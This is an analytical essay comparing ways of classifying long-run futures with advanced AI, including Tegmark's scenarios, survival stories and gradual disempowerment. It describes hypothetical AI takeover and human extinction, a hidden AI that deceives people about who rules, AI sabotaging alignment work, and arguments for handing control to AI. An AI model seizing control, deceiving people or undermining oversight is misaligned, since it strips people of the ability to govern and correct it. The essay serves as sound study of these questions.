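Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complains that no model, regression or spreadsheet lies behind the two extreme lines. That would be a serious fault in a forecast, but Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and wrote that there was little evidence for giving either much weight. A bigger problem for anyone ranking the paths is that we can learn so little about them from income. Income per head is total income divided by population, so under extinction it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. There is also no line for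 subordination, and a rich society under AI rule would follow the benign line just as closely as one that governed itself.

### Why humanity survives or dies

Some authors sort by cause. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to think that one of the premises fails, and the three philosophers describe four ways this could happen. The names are theirs:

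- *Technical Plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural Plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: extremely powerful AI exists, and people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them.

A person who relies on Technical Plateau has little to do, while one who relies on Cultural Plateau should be ready to use the next AI accident to win support for a ban. The stories can also overlap, since humanity might ban something that would have proved impossible anyway. Cappelen and his co-authors compare this to a castaway whom two shipping companies might rescue. If both send a boat, it doesn't much matter which company gets the credit for rescuing her. To work out her chances, she should ask how likely the second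 company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't.

Cappelen and colleagues use "survive" in an unusual sense. Humanity survives, as they define it, if for a few thousand years it avoids extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a *loss of autonomy*, in which AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Survival is compatible with a *loss of control*, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Their definition therefore counts only part of what the three-way grouping calls subordination as survival. They invite readers to substitute other terms, and the unusual definition doesn't harm their argument, but it would cause problems in a survey, where a person who ticked "humanity survives" might be endorsing permanent government by a machine.

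Extinction can also be sorted by cause. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides events that kill all or almost all humans into five categories. The first is unintentional killing, as in the paper's story of a robot-run economy that gradually covers farmland with solar panels until people starve. The other four are killings intended by states, other institutions, individuals, and the AI itself, in that order. An event that fits several categories goes into the earliest one. This rule makes the categories exclusive, but it also means that a killing intended by both a state and an AI is classed under states, and the AI category contains only events that fit none of the others. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent.

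*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert predictions into three doctrines. The *dominance doctrine* holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a large enough lead to easily neutralise everyone else's defences. The *extinction doctrine* holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and will then probably die out or permanently lose its power. The *replacement doctrine* is a looser family of views that AI will take over much of the work people do now without overturning the economy or the system of separate states.

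Two questions separate the three doctrines. The first is whether AI will be powerful enough to overturn the existing order. People who think it won't be hold the replacement doctrine. For everyone else, the second question is whether AI's operators can keep it under control. People who expect the operators to keep control hold the dominance doctrine, and those who expect them to lose it hold the extinction doctrine. This leaves no room for someone who expects humans to lose control to a superintelligence that treats them well, although some people in the 2026 dispute about handover hope for that. The extinction doctrine also covers futures in which humans survive under permanent subjugation. Amadori and his co-authors keep the name because extinction is the outcome its adherents most often predict, and because they consider the other outcomes similarly grave and irrevocable. An admirer of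 benevolent AI rule would dispute that last judgement. They also warn that the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp and that many experts hedge between them.

### Who rules: Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Tegmark's scenarios in *Life 3.0* match the three-way grouping most closely, because most of them specify who is in charge. The table follows Conn's (2017) summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* and applies the definitions of survival, subordination and extinction as strictly as possible. "Uploads" are human minds copied into computers.

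| Scenario | What happens | Class | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist peacefully under property rights | survival | Could the superintelligences abolish those rights if they wanted to? |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist peacefully without property, on a guaranteed income | survival | Do uploads count as human if they come to hold most of the power? |
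| Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces, for good or ill | survival | Can the confinement last, and how many people share control? |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state permanently stops progress towards superintelligence | survival | Most people have no say in anything |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish | survival | none |
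| Benevolent Dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | subordination | none |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible | subordination | Humans decide almost everything else |
| Protector God | A hidden AI promotes human happiness while people feel in control | subordination | The inhabitants would say they rule themselves |
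| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | subordination | none |
| Conquerors | An AI takes control and gets rid of humans | extinction | none |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | extinction | Has humanity ended or changed form? |
| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out by other means before anyone builds superintelligence | extinction | none |

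Seven of the twelve are doubtful, and the reasons vary.

**Descendants** meets the definition of extinction because no humans remain. This puts it in the same class as Conquerors, even though the last humans in Descendants feel like parents whose clever child will go further than they did. *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list posted online, puts a nearly identical entry called "Descendant AI" under futures "in which we survive". Someone who wants the human species to continue will use "we" differently here from someone who wants humanity's projects to continue. Whether such successors could make up for the loss of humanity is a separate question about value.

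The **Protector God** scenario is a form of subordination because the AI holds final control. The AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control. Ordinary experience would be the same in a world where humans really do rule themselves. Someone who ranks this scenario below survival must therefore care about who is actually in control, and not only about what life is like. That is reasonable, but the scenario makes it hard to separate the two concerns.

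**Gatekeeper.** The AI decides only whether anyone may build another superintelligence, and humans decide everything else. This seems to be a mild form of subordination rather than survival, because nobody can ever dismiss the gatekeeper. Germany's constitution also puts some questions beyond a vote, by forbidding amendments that would abolish certain basic principles, but Germans still control their country and could adopt a new constitution. Sienicki and Sienicki propose testing whether people have a realistic way to take a decision back, and here they have none. The decision is also important, since in Tegmark's story it holds back technological progress for ever.

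In **Enslaved God**, humans are in charge only as long as the AI stays confined. People have to keep maintaining that confinement, as they do the status quo in Yamakawa's flowchart, and a single failure could lead to Conquerors or Zookeeper. If only a few people control the AI, say six, everyone else has as little power as the subjects in Benevolent Dictator, and perhaps worse prospects, because Tegmark leaves open whether the controllers use the AI well. And if those six come to follow the AI's advice on everything because it is always better than their own judgment, it becomes hard to say in what sense they control it.

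The 1984 scenario meets the definition of survival because some humans keep final control, but meeting that definition guarantees little else. The Gatekeeper's subjects have far more freedom than the citizens of 1984, yet the Gatekeeper scenario is classed as subordination because the three-way grouping depends only on whether the ruler is human.

The twelve scenarios also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence survey, which asked people what sort of future they want. A study guide from SuperSummary sorts them into a different three groups: peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. Coexistence includes the Enslaved God, where humans rule the AI, and would have to include the Benevolent Dictator, where the AI rules humans. 1984 joins Reversion under prevention. This grouping works well for someone deciding whether to build superintelligence,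 but is no use to someone who mainly wants humans to stay in charge, because it puts human rule and AI rule in the same group.

### Why the groupings don't translate

One grouping translates into another only if each of its classes fits wholly inside a class of the other. Countries translate into continents this way, except for a few, such as Turkey, that span two continents. The groupings of long-run futures mostly don't translate into one another.

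Cultural Plateau includes the surveillance state of 1984, but also a free and prosperous world that has banned dangerous AI by treaty. Ord would call 1984 an unrecoverable dystopia, while the treaty world need not be a catastrophe of any kind. So knowing that a future belongs to Cultural Plateau isn't enough to place it in Ord's classification. Ord's categories don't determine the survival story either. His dystopias include a police state that banned AI, where humanity survives through Cultural Plateau, and a police state that controls everyone with the help of a confined superintelligence, where humanity survives through Oversight.

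Three of Tegmark's scenarios show how far apart the results can be:

| Grouping | Benevolent Dictator | 1984 | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way grouping | subordination | survival | extinction |
| Bostrom's four catastrophes | flawed realisation, or no catastrophe | permanent stagnation | flawed realisation, or no catastrophe |
| Ord's three catastrophes | dystopia, or no catastrophe | dystopia | dystopia, or no catastrophe |
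| Baum's four trajectories | technological transformation | status quo, perhaps catastrophe | technological transformation |
| Survival stories | survival through Alignment | survival through Cultural Plateau | humanity does not survive |

Several cells contain an "or" because Bostrom and Ord sort outcomes partly by value, and Tegmark doesn't specify how valuable these worlds are. If the machines in Descendants have no conscious experience, the scenario fits Bostrom's flawed realisation. Ord gives deliberate replacement by machines that can't feel as an example of a dystopia people might choose. If the machines lead rich lives, the classification depends on whether their achievements count as humanity's. Ord's definition allows this, since he lets "humanity" include new kinds of moral agents that humans might bring about.

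The labels hide these differences because authors use the same few words for different outcomes. "Extinction" in the three-way grouping includes a peaceful end from falling birth rates, which Critch and Tsimerman exclude. Their "omnicide" includes disasters that leave a few people alive. The extinction doctrine goes further and includes subjugation. A reader who compares statements about "extinction" from these sources is therefore comparing claims about different sets of outcomes.

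Analysts can combine two groupings by pairing each class in one with each class in the other, as in morphological analysis. Ord's three catastrophes plus "no catastrophe" make four classes, and the four survival stories plus "humanity does not survive" make five. Pairing them gives twenty combinations, including some impossible ones. Each combination places an outcome in both groupings, which gives more information than either grouping alone.

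### Three classes, twelve or seventy-three

*60+ Possible Futures* is at the other extreme, with 73 entries. Of these, 22 are futures without artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 51 are futures with it. Humans die in eight of the 51 and survive in the other 43. The compiler offered to add any suggestion that didn't substantially overlap with an existing entry and that the compiler thought had at least a 0.01 per cent chance of happening.

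A list this long helps identify scenarios that shorter ones have missed. In "Terrorists", decades of attacks on the main developers frighten researchers away from AGI. In "Catastrophic risk tax", economists work out how to charge developers for the dangers they create, and the work becomes unprofitable. Neither scenario involves a scientific barrier or a ban, so neither fits easily into the four survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues raise a similar borderline case, in which progress stalls for lack of funding. The list also distinguishes a gatekeeper that stays for centuries from one that blocks further AGI and then destroys itself. There is little doubt about how to classify the second version, because no AI is left to rule anyone.

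Tegmark's twelve scenarios are also biased against stopping short of superintelligence. A reader who wants that outcome can choose 1984, Reversion or Self-destruction, which are all grim or at least austere. Egalitarian Utopia has no superintelligence either, but its defining feature is the abolition of property. The long list includes "Successful Treaty", in which world leaders agree to cap the computing power that developers may use and enforce the cap strongly. Mowshowitz might rank that scenario first, but none of Tegmark's twelve resembles it.

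The drawback is that nobody can hold 73 futures in mind. Comparing every pair takes 3 judgements for three classes, 66 for twelve and 2,628 for seventy-three. Quicker ranking methods exist, but a person would still have to decide whether "Oracle AI", which answers questions, is better than "Genie AI", which grants wishes. Many people would have no view until asked, and their answer might change the next day.

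The level of detail is also uneven. Three entries describe a decisive act that permanently prevents AGI, and differ only in whether humans, enhanced humans or a narrow AI system carry it out. A single entry, "Destruction by humanity", covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology, narrow AI and climate change. The headings don't help much with ranking, because they group the 43 survival entries by how normal life is, how different humans have become, and whether the universe "gets optimized". "Enslaving AI", in which a machine kills anyone who refuses to work for it, shares a heading with "Simulated paradise AI". A commenter recommended the list as an exercise for people who are nearly certain of one future, and it is probably better suited to that than to ranking.

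Tegmark's twelve scenarios are a reasonable compromise for a reader who wants to discover what she cares about. Each is specific enough to like or dislike, and comparing Protector God with Benevolent Dictator can show her whether she minds being deceived. Three classes are easier to remember and to use in a survey of thousands of people, and the main divisions between them are clear. But someone who ranks survival first can't say that she was thinking of Egalitarian Utopia, or that she would prefer Benevolent Dictator to 1984.

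## What the three-way grouping takes for granted

People who rank survival, subordination and extinction in that order, as increasing losses for humanity, tend to make assumptions that aren't part of the definitions. For example, they assume that humans would lose control at some identifiable moment, or that life would be worse without control. These assumptions are harmless for some purposes, but each is false in some futures that writers on AI take seriously.

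### Survival, capacity and agency

The three dimensions that Sienicki and Sienicki use are biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency. If capacity and agency are each either present or absent, living humans can be in four situations:

| Civilisational capacity? | Human agency? | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | A rich world that governs itself | survival |
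| no | yes | A few thousand farmers among ruins, with no AI above them | survival |
| yes | no | Prosperous cities under permanent AI government | subordination |
| no | no | Survivors of a collapse, living in a reserve that an AI runs | subordination |

The farmers have lost medicine, industry and most of what their ancestors knew, while the people in the prosperous cities have lost any say over humanity's future. Neither group's losses include all of the other's, so we can't tell which is worse off by counting losses.

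The two yes/no columns also simplify a lot. Sienicki and Sienicki treat agency as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1, and give no threshold at which it stops being meaningful. They add that a description of the world at one moment can't show whether a loss is permanent. Two societies may look equally ruined after a disaster, but the one that kept its knowledge and ability to organise may recover while the other never does.

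The definitions of survival and subordination assume that either humans or AI systems have final control, but perhaps nobody will. Competing companies, armies and automated agencies could carry humanity along a course that no person or machine can change. This case fits neither definition, and the easiest fix is to count it as subordination, even though nobody is in charge.

The best reason to leave capacity out is that most arguments about AI concern death or loss of control. Someone asking for a ranking can add a clause telling people to assume that civilisation stays intact, which rules out the farmers and the reserve. This works unless collapse is a serious possibility on the paths under discussion, as it would be if the alternative to AI rule were a world war.

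### Losing control without an event

"Losing control" suggests an event, such as a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any such event. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. Firms needed workers and governments needed taxpayers. A culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves would not have lasted. If AI can do what people do, and do it better, this need disappears, along with much of the pressure to treat people well.

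In the economy, AI replaces people in their jobs and then in decisions about production and investment. In culture, AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and provide some of their companionship, so they increasingly influence what people want. The state relies on taxes from AI profits, which gives officials less reason to listen to citizens. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in the others. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on changing voters' minds. All of this can happen without AI systems seeking power together, because anyone who refuses to automate risks being displaced by others who automate.

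Suppose AI writes a tenth of a parliament's bills in 2035, half of them in 2045 and all of them in 2060. By then no member can follow what the laws do, though the parliament still has all its legal powers. If every country does the same, humanity has moved from survival to subordination, but we can't say when. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly continue to extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and could lose their claim to them.

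The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum. Its author agrees that wages would disappear but points out that some humans would still own capital and could have AI invest it for them. AI workers might earn wages too, but people can build more computing hardware quickly, so competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income. Humans with money would still decide which culture to pay for, and people might copy those who were visibly flourishing. On the state, the author asks why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power when truthful AI advisers could warn them. The author guesses that if people solve alignment, meaning they can make AI do what its developers intend, the disempowerment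 of *all* humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power, or than a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

One answer is that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has no say over the rates. But the English monarchy is an awkward example of a quiet loss of power, because Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649 and his son James II fled the country in 1688. Another answer, which a co-author of the original paper gives in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is that even if everyone had a loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve collective problems. States in an arms race could all send brilliant AI diplomats and still never reach a settlement, because the diplomats would try to outmanoeuvre one another with threats and commitments. The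 co-author is not certain of this, and thinks it depends mainly on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also presents the strongest case its author could make for the other side, which the author found more convincing than expected. In this story, there are about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs. People come to accept that AI systems spend some resources on their own aims, and those who object hold a shrinking share of the economy. The story depends on AI staying somewhat misaligned for years without seeking power. The author doubts this would last, because millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment and would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

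Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All their feedback loops make matters worse, whereas past technologies have also provoked resistance. Expectations can matter as much as the technology, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological one. His argument gives good reason to expect a path with more branches and reversals, but less reason to expect that the opposition would win.

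These disputes affect which class a gradual path ends in. If *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is right, most people lose their influence but a small elite keeps final control, so the result counts as survival. Assuming a single event does little harm to a ranking of end states, since an end state can be clear even when nobody can date its beginning. The assumption is riskier in a forecast of whether humans will have lost control "by 2100", and for anyone waiting for a definite moment to object.

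### A cruel dictator and a kind guardian

The grouping counts a world as survival even if a human dictator commands every army and every powerful AI system, imprisons his critics and leaves most people hungry. It counts a world as subordination if an AI guardian has the last word on all large questions, even when people there are healthy, well fed and free to live much as they like. Someone who cares only about how people's lives go would much prefer the guardian's world, so she would mislead us if she gave the usual ranking of survival above subordination.

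"Loss of control" can mean several things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that Bales distinguished three ways for AI to disempower people in 2024. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Subordination as defined here requires only disenfranchisement. The guardian disenfranchises everyone but may leave them better able to get most of what they want. The dictator, though human, does the equivalent of all three to nearly everybody.

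*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also offers a framework in which humanity could keep control over the things people care about without keeping control over AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, and that doing so might even increase people's effective control over their situation. This argument depends heavily on what counts as "aligned" and on who can check whether an AI meets that standard.

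People who still want humans to keep control can argue that control protects welfare over time. People in the guardian's world depend on its kindness and can do nothing if that kindness fades. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines whether an arrangement that benefits both sides would last once AI is far more capable than people. Laws might protect humans, but whether those laws last depends on how much they burden the AI relative to its output. In one version of the paper's model, imperfect alignment remains sufficient if human productivity rises as fast as AI capability, though it is hard to see how people would keep up. Otherwise, humans risk becoming what the paper calls the domesticated partner. A guardian that cared about people as much as about its own aims would presumably treat them well without any pressure, so the argument is strongest against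 guardians that care less.

Other people value self-government for its own sake. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a liberal tradition in which no agent, however wise or well-intentioned, has the right to impose its values on others. A liberal of this kind would object to both the dictator and the guardian, even if the guardian never made a mistake. She would judge either world by whether people can leave and live by their own rules. But the essay notes that some power has to enforce the right to leave, and nobody can leave the reach of that power.

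Control and welfare may still go together often enough to justify treating them as a package. This is an empirical question about AI systems that don't yet exist, and a person's answer could decide her ranking. Asking her about the dictator and the guardian separately would show whether it does. How much weight to give people's contentment under AI rule is a separate problem.

### Some humans can rule others

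Survival requires only that *some* humans keep final control, and as in Tegmark's Enslaved God, they could be a very small group.

The process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could produce such a group without a coup. When citizens' labour is no longer valuable, states have less incentive to look after them, and influence passes to capital owners, executives and officials. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats this outcome as much more plausible than one in which AI disempowers everyone. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* raises a similar problem. If AI remains a tool, the powerful party in its model is the people who control the AI, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else.

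Regions could also have different fates. Suppose Europe keeps its elected governments while another bloc hands all large decisions to an AI. "Humanity" would then have no single status, unless one bloc became strong enough to decide for both. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* includes a version on a much larger scale, in which humans agree with their AI successors to accept a bounded part of the universe in return for surviving and flourishing there. They would have final control over that part and none over the rest. This looks like survival unless the AIs can take the territory back, in which case it looks like subordination.

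Extinction is the only one of the three classes in which everyone alive is certain to share the same fate. Ignoring distribution does least harm when comparing extinction with all other outcomes, because that comparison may not require knowing who rules. "Some humans" also marks a real boundary, because human rulers need air, food and a habitable planet, and policies that secure these for the rulers will tend to keep the species going. Those rulers may still treat their subjects terribly. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that anyone measuring human agency in practice would have to specify how influence is distributed and which decisions people can still contest. Someone ranking survival against subordination needs to do the same, since she might prefer AI rule to rule by eight strangers but not to democracy.

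### How long an end state has to last

Because these definitions use the words "final" and "permanent", how they classify a history depends on the period considered. Suppose humans govern themselves until 2150, an AI governs them until 2900, people then regain control, and the last human dies a million years later. Judged by conditions in 2100, this is survival, but in 2500 it looks like subordination. Over the whole period it is extinction, as is every other history if humans eventually die out in all of them. The definitions therefore need to specify a period, as Cappelen and colleagues' definition of survival does by covering a few thousand years.

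In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) use a much earlier starting point for the far future. Following earlier philosophers, they place it a surprisingly long time after a decision, such as 100 years. Among the ways AI could affect the far future, they list *lock-in*, which fixes important aspects of the world for an extremely long time, as in a robust totalitarian regime. They distinguish lock-in from other persistent changes that affect how good the world is at every later point, such as eliminating all disease. Eliminating disease could happen within survival or subordination and make either much better.

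Lock-in is hard to achieve. A regime that wants to last has to prevent revolts and outlast or absorb its rivals. It also has to survive disasters and keep its own leaders, human or machine, from changing its aims. If the chance that it falls in any one year is *h*, and stays the same, then

chance of lasting *n* years = (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If a regime has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have at least even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending must be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million.

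Advanced AI might change this. An AI ruler need not age, could keep copies of itself in many places, and could watch for rebellion everywhere at once. It could also lower *h* as it learned, in which case the formula's constant risk would overstate the danger to the regime. These are reasons to think lock-in is possible, but claiming that a particular society is locked in requires further support. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about all their endpoints. A society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will, and anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why every realistic path to recovery would stay closed.

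Many people who want survival don't want it to be an end state in this sense either. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes "waypoint" visions, whose supporters think humanity knows too little about value to commit itself permanently. They want a stable position from which later generations can choose better. A constitution that nobody could amend would worry them, even if they liked everything in it.

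Extinction comes closest to being permanent, at least if nobody can recreate humans afterwards. Assuming that the other two classes are permanent is useful for finding out what people value. For example, a questioner can ask people whether they object more to a million years of AI rule than to a century of it. But it's a mistake to assume permanence when planning, because a society that might escape from AI rule has reason to preserve the means of escaping.

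### Minds that aren't human

The three classes describe only what happens to humans. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about *digital minds*, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked about minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning the capacity for their lives to go well or badly. The median estimates were a 90 per cent probability that such minds are possible in principle, and a 20 per cent probability that they will be created by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

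The experts also considered what would happen if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimates imply that within five years of its creation, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. These estimates don't show whether the lives would be good, and the experts had no consensus on that, though they leaned slightly towards thinking they would be. Some expected developers to design digital minds for wellbeing, or the minds to modify themselves for the better. Others expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

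If these minds count morally, each class contains futures that differ enormously:

| Class | Digital minds do well | Digital minds suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Humans govern themselves and live alongside flourishing digital minds | Humans live in comfort on the labour of billions of suffering minds |
| Subordination | An AI government looks after humans and digital minds | The ruling AI exploits both |
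| Extinction | Successors with good lives replace humanity | Successors with miserable lives replace humanity |

A person who gives digital minds equal moral weight might rank the future with comfortable humans and suffering digital workers below some futures without any humans. She would also have to consider how humans keep control. Some of the experts noted that monitoring and shutdown procedures could harm digital minds, while welfare protections could make AI harder to control. In such cases, the measures that secure human survival would make the resulting future worse. Others thought controlling AI and protecting its welfare were compatible, since AI that shares human goals needs less coercion. Caviola and Saad found little agreement on whether the two aims would conflict.

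Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Their timing estimates have some outside support from a larger 2025 survey they cite, by Dreksler, Caviola and others. In that survey, AI researchers and members of the American public both gave 2050 as the median year by which AI with subjective experience was as likely as not. Both groups could still be wrong, since nobody knows how to detect consciousness reliably in a machine.

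A first ranking could reasonably leave out digital minds. Most people have no settled view about them, and including them would mix a question about humanity's future with one about the nature of consciousness. The questioner could ask people to suppose that no AI system has feelings, or that digital minds fare equally well in every class. Either assumption is a fair way to isolate what people think about humans, but the resulting order may not apply to the real world, where digital minds could be treated very differently under human control than under AI control.

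### How much surviving futures can differ

The futures inside a class may differ in value by more than the classes themselves do. The best-known argument for this comes from MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought. The series divides the expected value of the future into two parts. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define *Surviving* as the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, and *Flourishing* as the expected value of the future if humanity does survive in that sense. Counting futures in which humanity fails to survive as zero,

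expected value = Surviving × Flourishing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future. The expected value is their product, 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 0.10, but so would raising Flourishing to just 0.125. Raising Flourishing to 0.5, with the same risk of catastrophe, would bring the expected value to 0.40. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we are closer to the maximum on Surviving than on Flourishing, which leaves more to gain from improving the futures in which humanity survives. If Flourishing were already 0.9, the conclusion would reverse, because removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.18, while raising Flourishing to 1 would add only 0.08.

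The argument therefore depends on how much of the achievable value a typical surviving future would capture. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of that value, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best. A summary on LessWrong, *How Hard to Achieve Is Eutopia*, calls the opposite view "easy eutopia". On that view, a society would reach a near-best future in many different ways, even without aiming for one.

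Part of the case for a narrow target rests on the assumption that a future's value is the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, perhaps including how well people live, how many flourish and how well digital minds are treated. A future that reaches 80 per cent of the ideal on each has 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of the value of the best future. At 50 per cent on each, it has about 3 per cent. One serious failure can ruin a future that does well in every other respect, much as we might condemn a rich and cultured society because it depended on slavery.

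Someone could reply that values add up instead of multiplying, so that 80 per cent on everything gives 80 per cent overall. Multiplication is plausible where one factor determines how much another is worth, such as the number of lives and the quality of each. It's less plausible for art and scientific knowledge, since a world without one can still benefit from the other. The ranking also depends on how value grows with the number of good lives. If it rises in proportion, a flourishing civilisation on one planet has a tiny fraction of the value of one spread across a galaxy, but if it levels off quickly towards an upper limit, the two may be nearly equally good. Many people who rank survival first probably hold something like the second view, or have never considered the question.

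A narrow target may also be easier to hit than it looks. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet powered flight is common because engineers aimed for it. Humanity could similarly reach a near-best future if most people came to accept the right moral view and acted on it, or if those who held it could strike a good bargain with everyone else. However, engineers could tell when a design had failed, while people may never agree on whether they have missed the best future.

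"Surviving" in these essays doesn't correspond exactly to the survival class. A valuable future under AI rule would count as Surviving, while permanent rule by a human tyrant would not if it left the future worth almost nothing. The essays' calculation therefore can't replace a ranking of survival above subordination. But it shows that "survival" can't be treated as a single level of value unless the person ranking the scenarios holds something close to easy eutopia, or cares much more about avoiding disaster than about what comes after.

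### When three classes are enough

A coarse grouping works well when a decision mainly changes how likely one class of futures is and has little effect on what the futures in that class are like. For example, a rule that makes it harder for terrorists to design a pathogen with AI lowers the chance of extinction, and probably has little effect on who governs or how digital minds fare. Someone can support the rule without deciding whether they prefer a kind guardian to a human dictator.

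The three classes are also suitable for opening a conversation or a survey. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing, so questions about extinction and permanent loss of control are a sensible place to start. A questioner can easily improve these questions by adding details, such as asking people to imagine the year 3000, with civilisation intact, no conscious machines, and humans living equally well whether an elected government or an AI has the final say. The answers would then depend almost entirely on people's views about control.

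More detail is necessary when a policy changes what survival or subordination would be like. For example, enforcing a treaty that bans superintelligence might require worldwide surveillance. Supporters who rank survival first would still have to find out whether the treaty would lead to a future more like "Successful Treaty" or more like 1984.

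## How the choice of categories changes probability estimates

Detail makes a scenario easier to rank, but it also changes how likely the scenario seems. Splitting a class in two, merging two classes or leaving one off the list can change perceived likelihood too. None of these changes alters the world, so they shouldn't make a person's probabilities inconsistent, but since the 1970s psychologists have found many cases in which they do.

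### Detailed stories

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named violations of this rule the *conjunction fallacy* in a 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students asked which statement was more probable, 85 per cent picked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

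Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent in the first group and 0.47 per cent in the second. Mentioning an invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, and the more specific event seemed over three times as likely.

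Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reply that "probable" can mean "makes a good story" in everyday English, and that people reason better about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found some support for the second point. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of participants gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25 per cent did. The ambiguity of "probable" explains the answers about Linda better than those of the analysts, who gave numbers and never saw the two versions side by side. Frequencies are also hard to apply to the future of humanity, which will happen only once.

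A detailed AI story such as *AI 2027* could mislead readers in the same way as the invasion of Poland example, because it gives a cause for every step. Each extra step can only lower the probability of the whole story. If ten steps each have a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. This doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, since it could happen in many other ways. People are also bad at allowing for possibilities they haven't been shown.

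### Missing branches

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how the choice of categories changes probability estimates in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs divided the reasons a car might not start into six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated each branch's share of failures, and gave "all other problems" 7.8 per cent on average.

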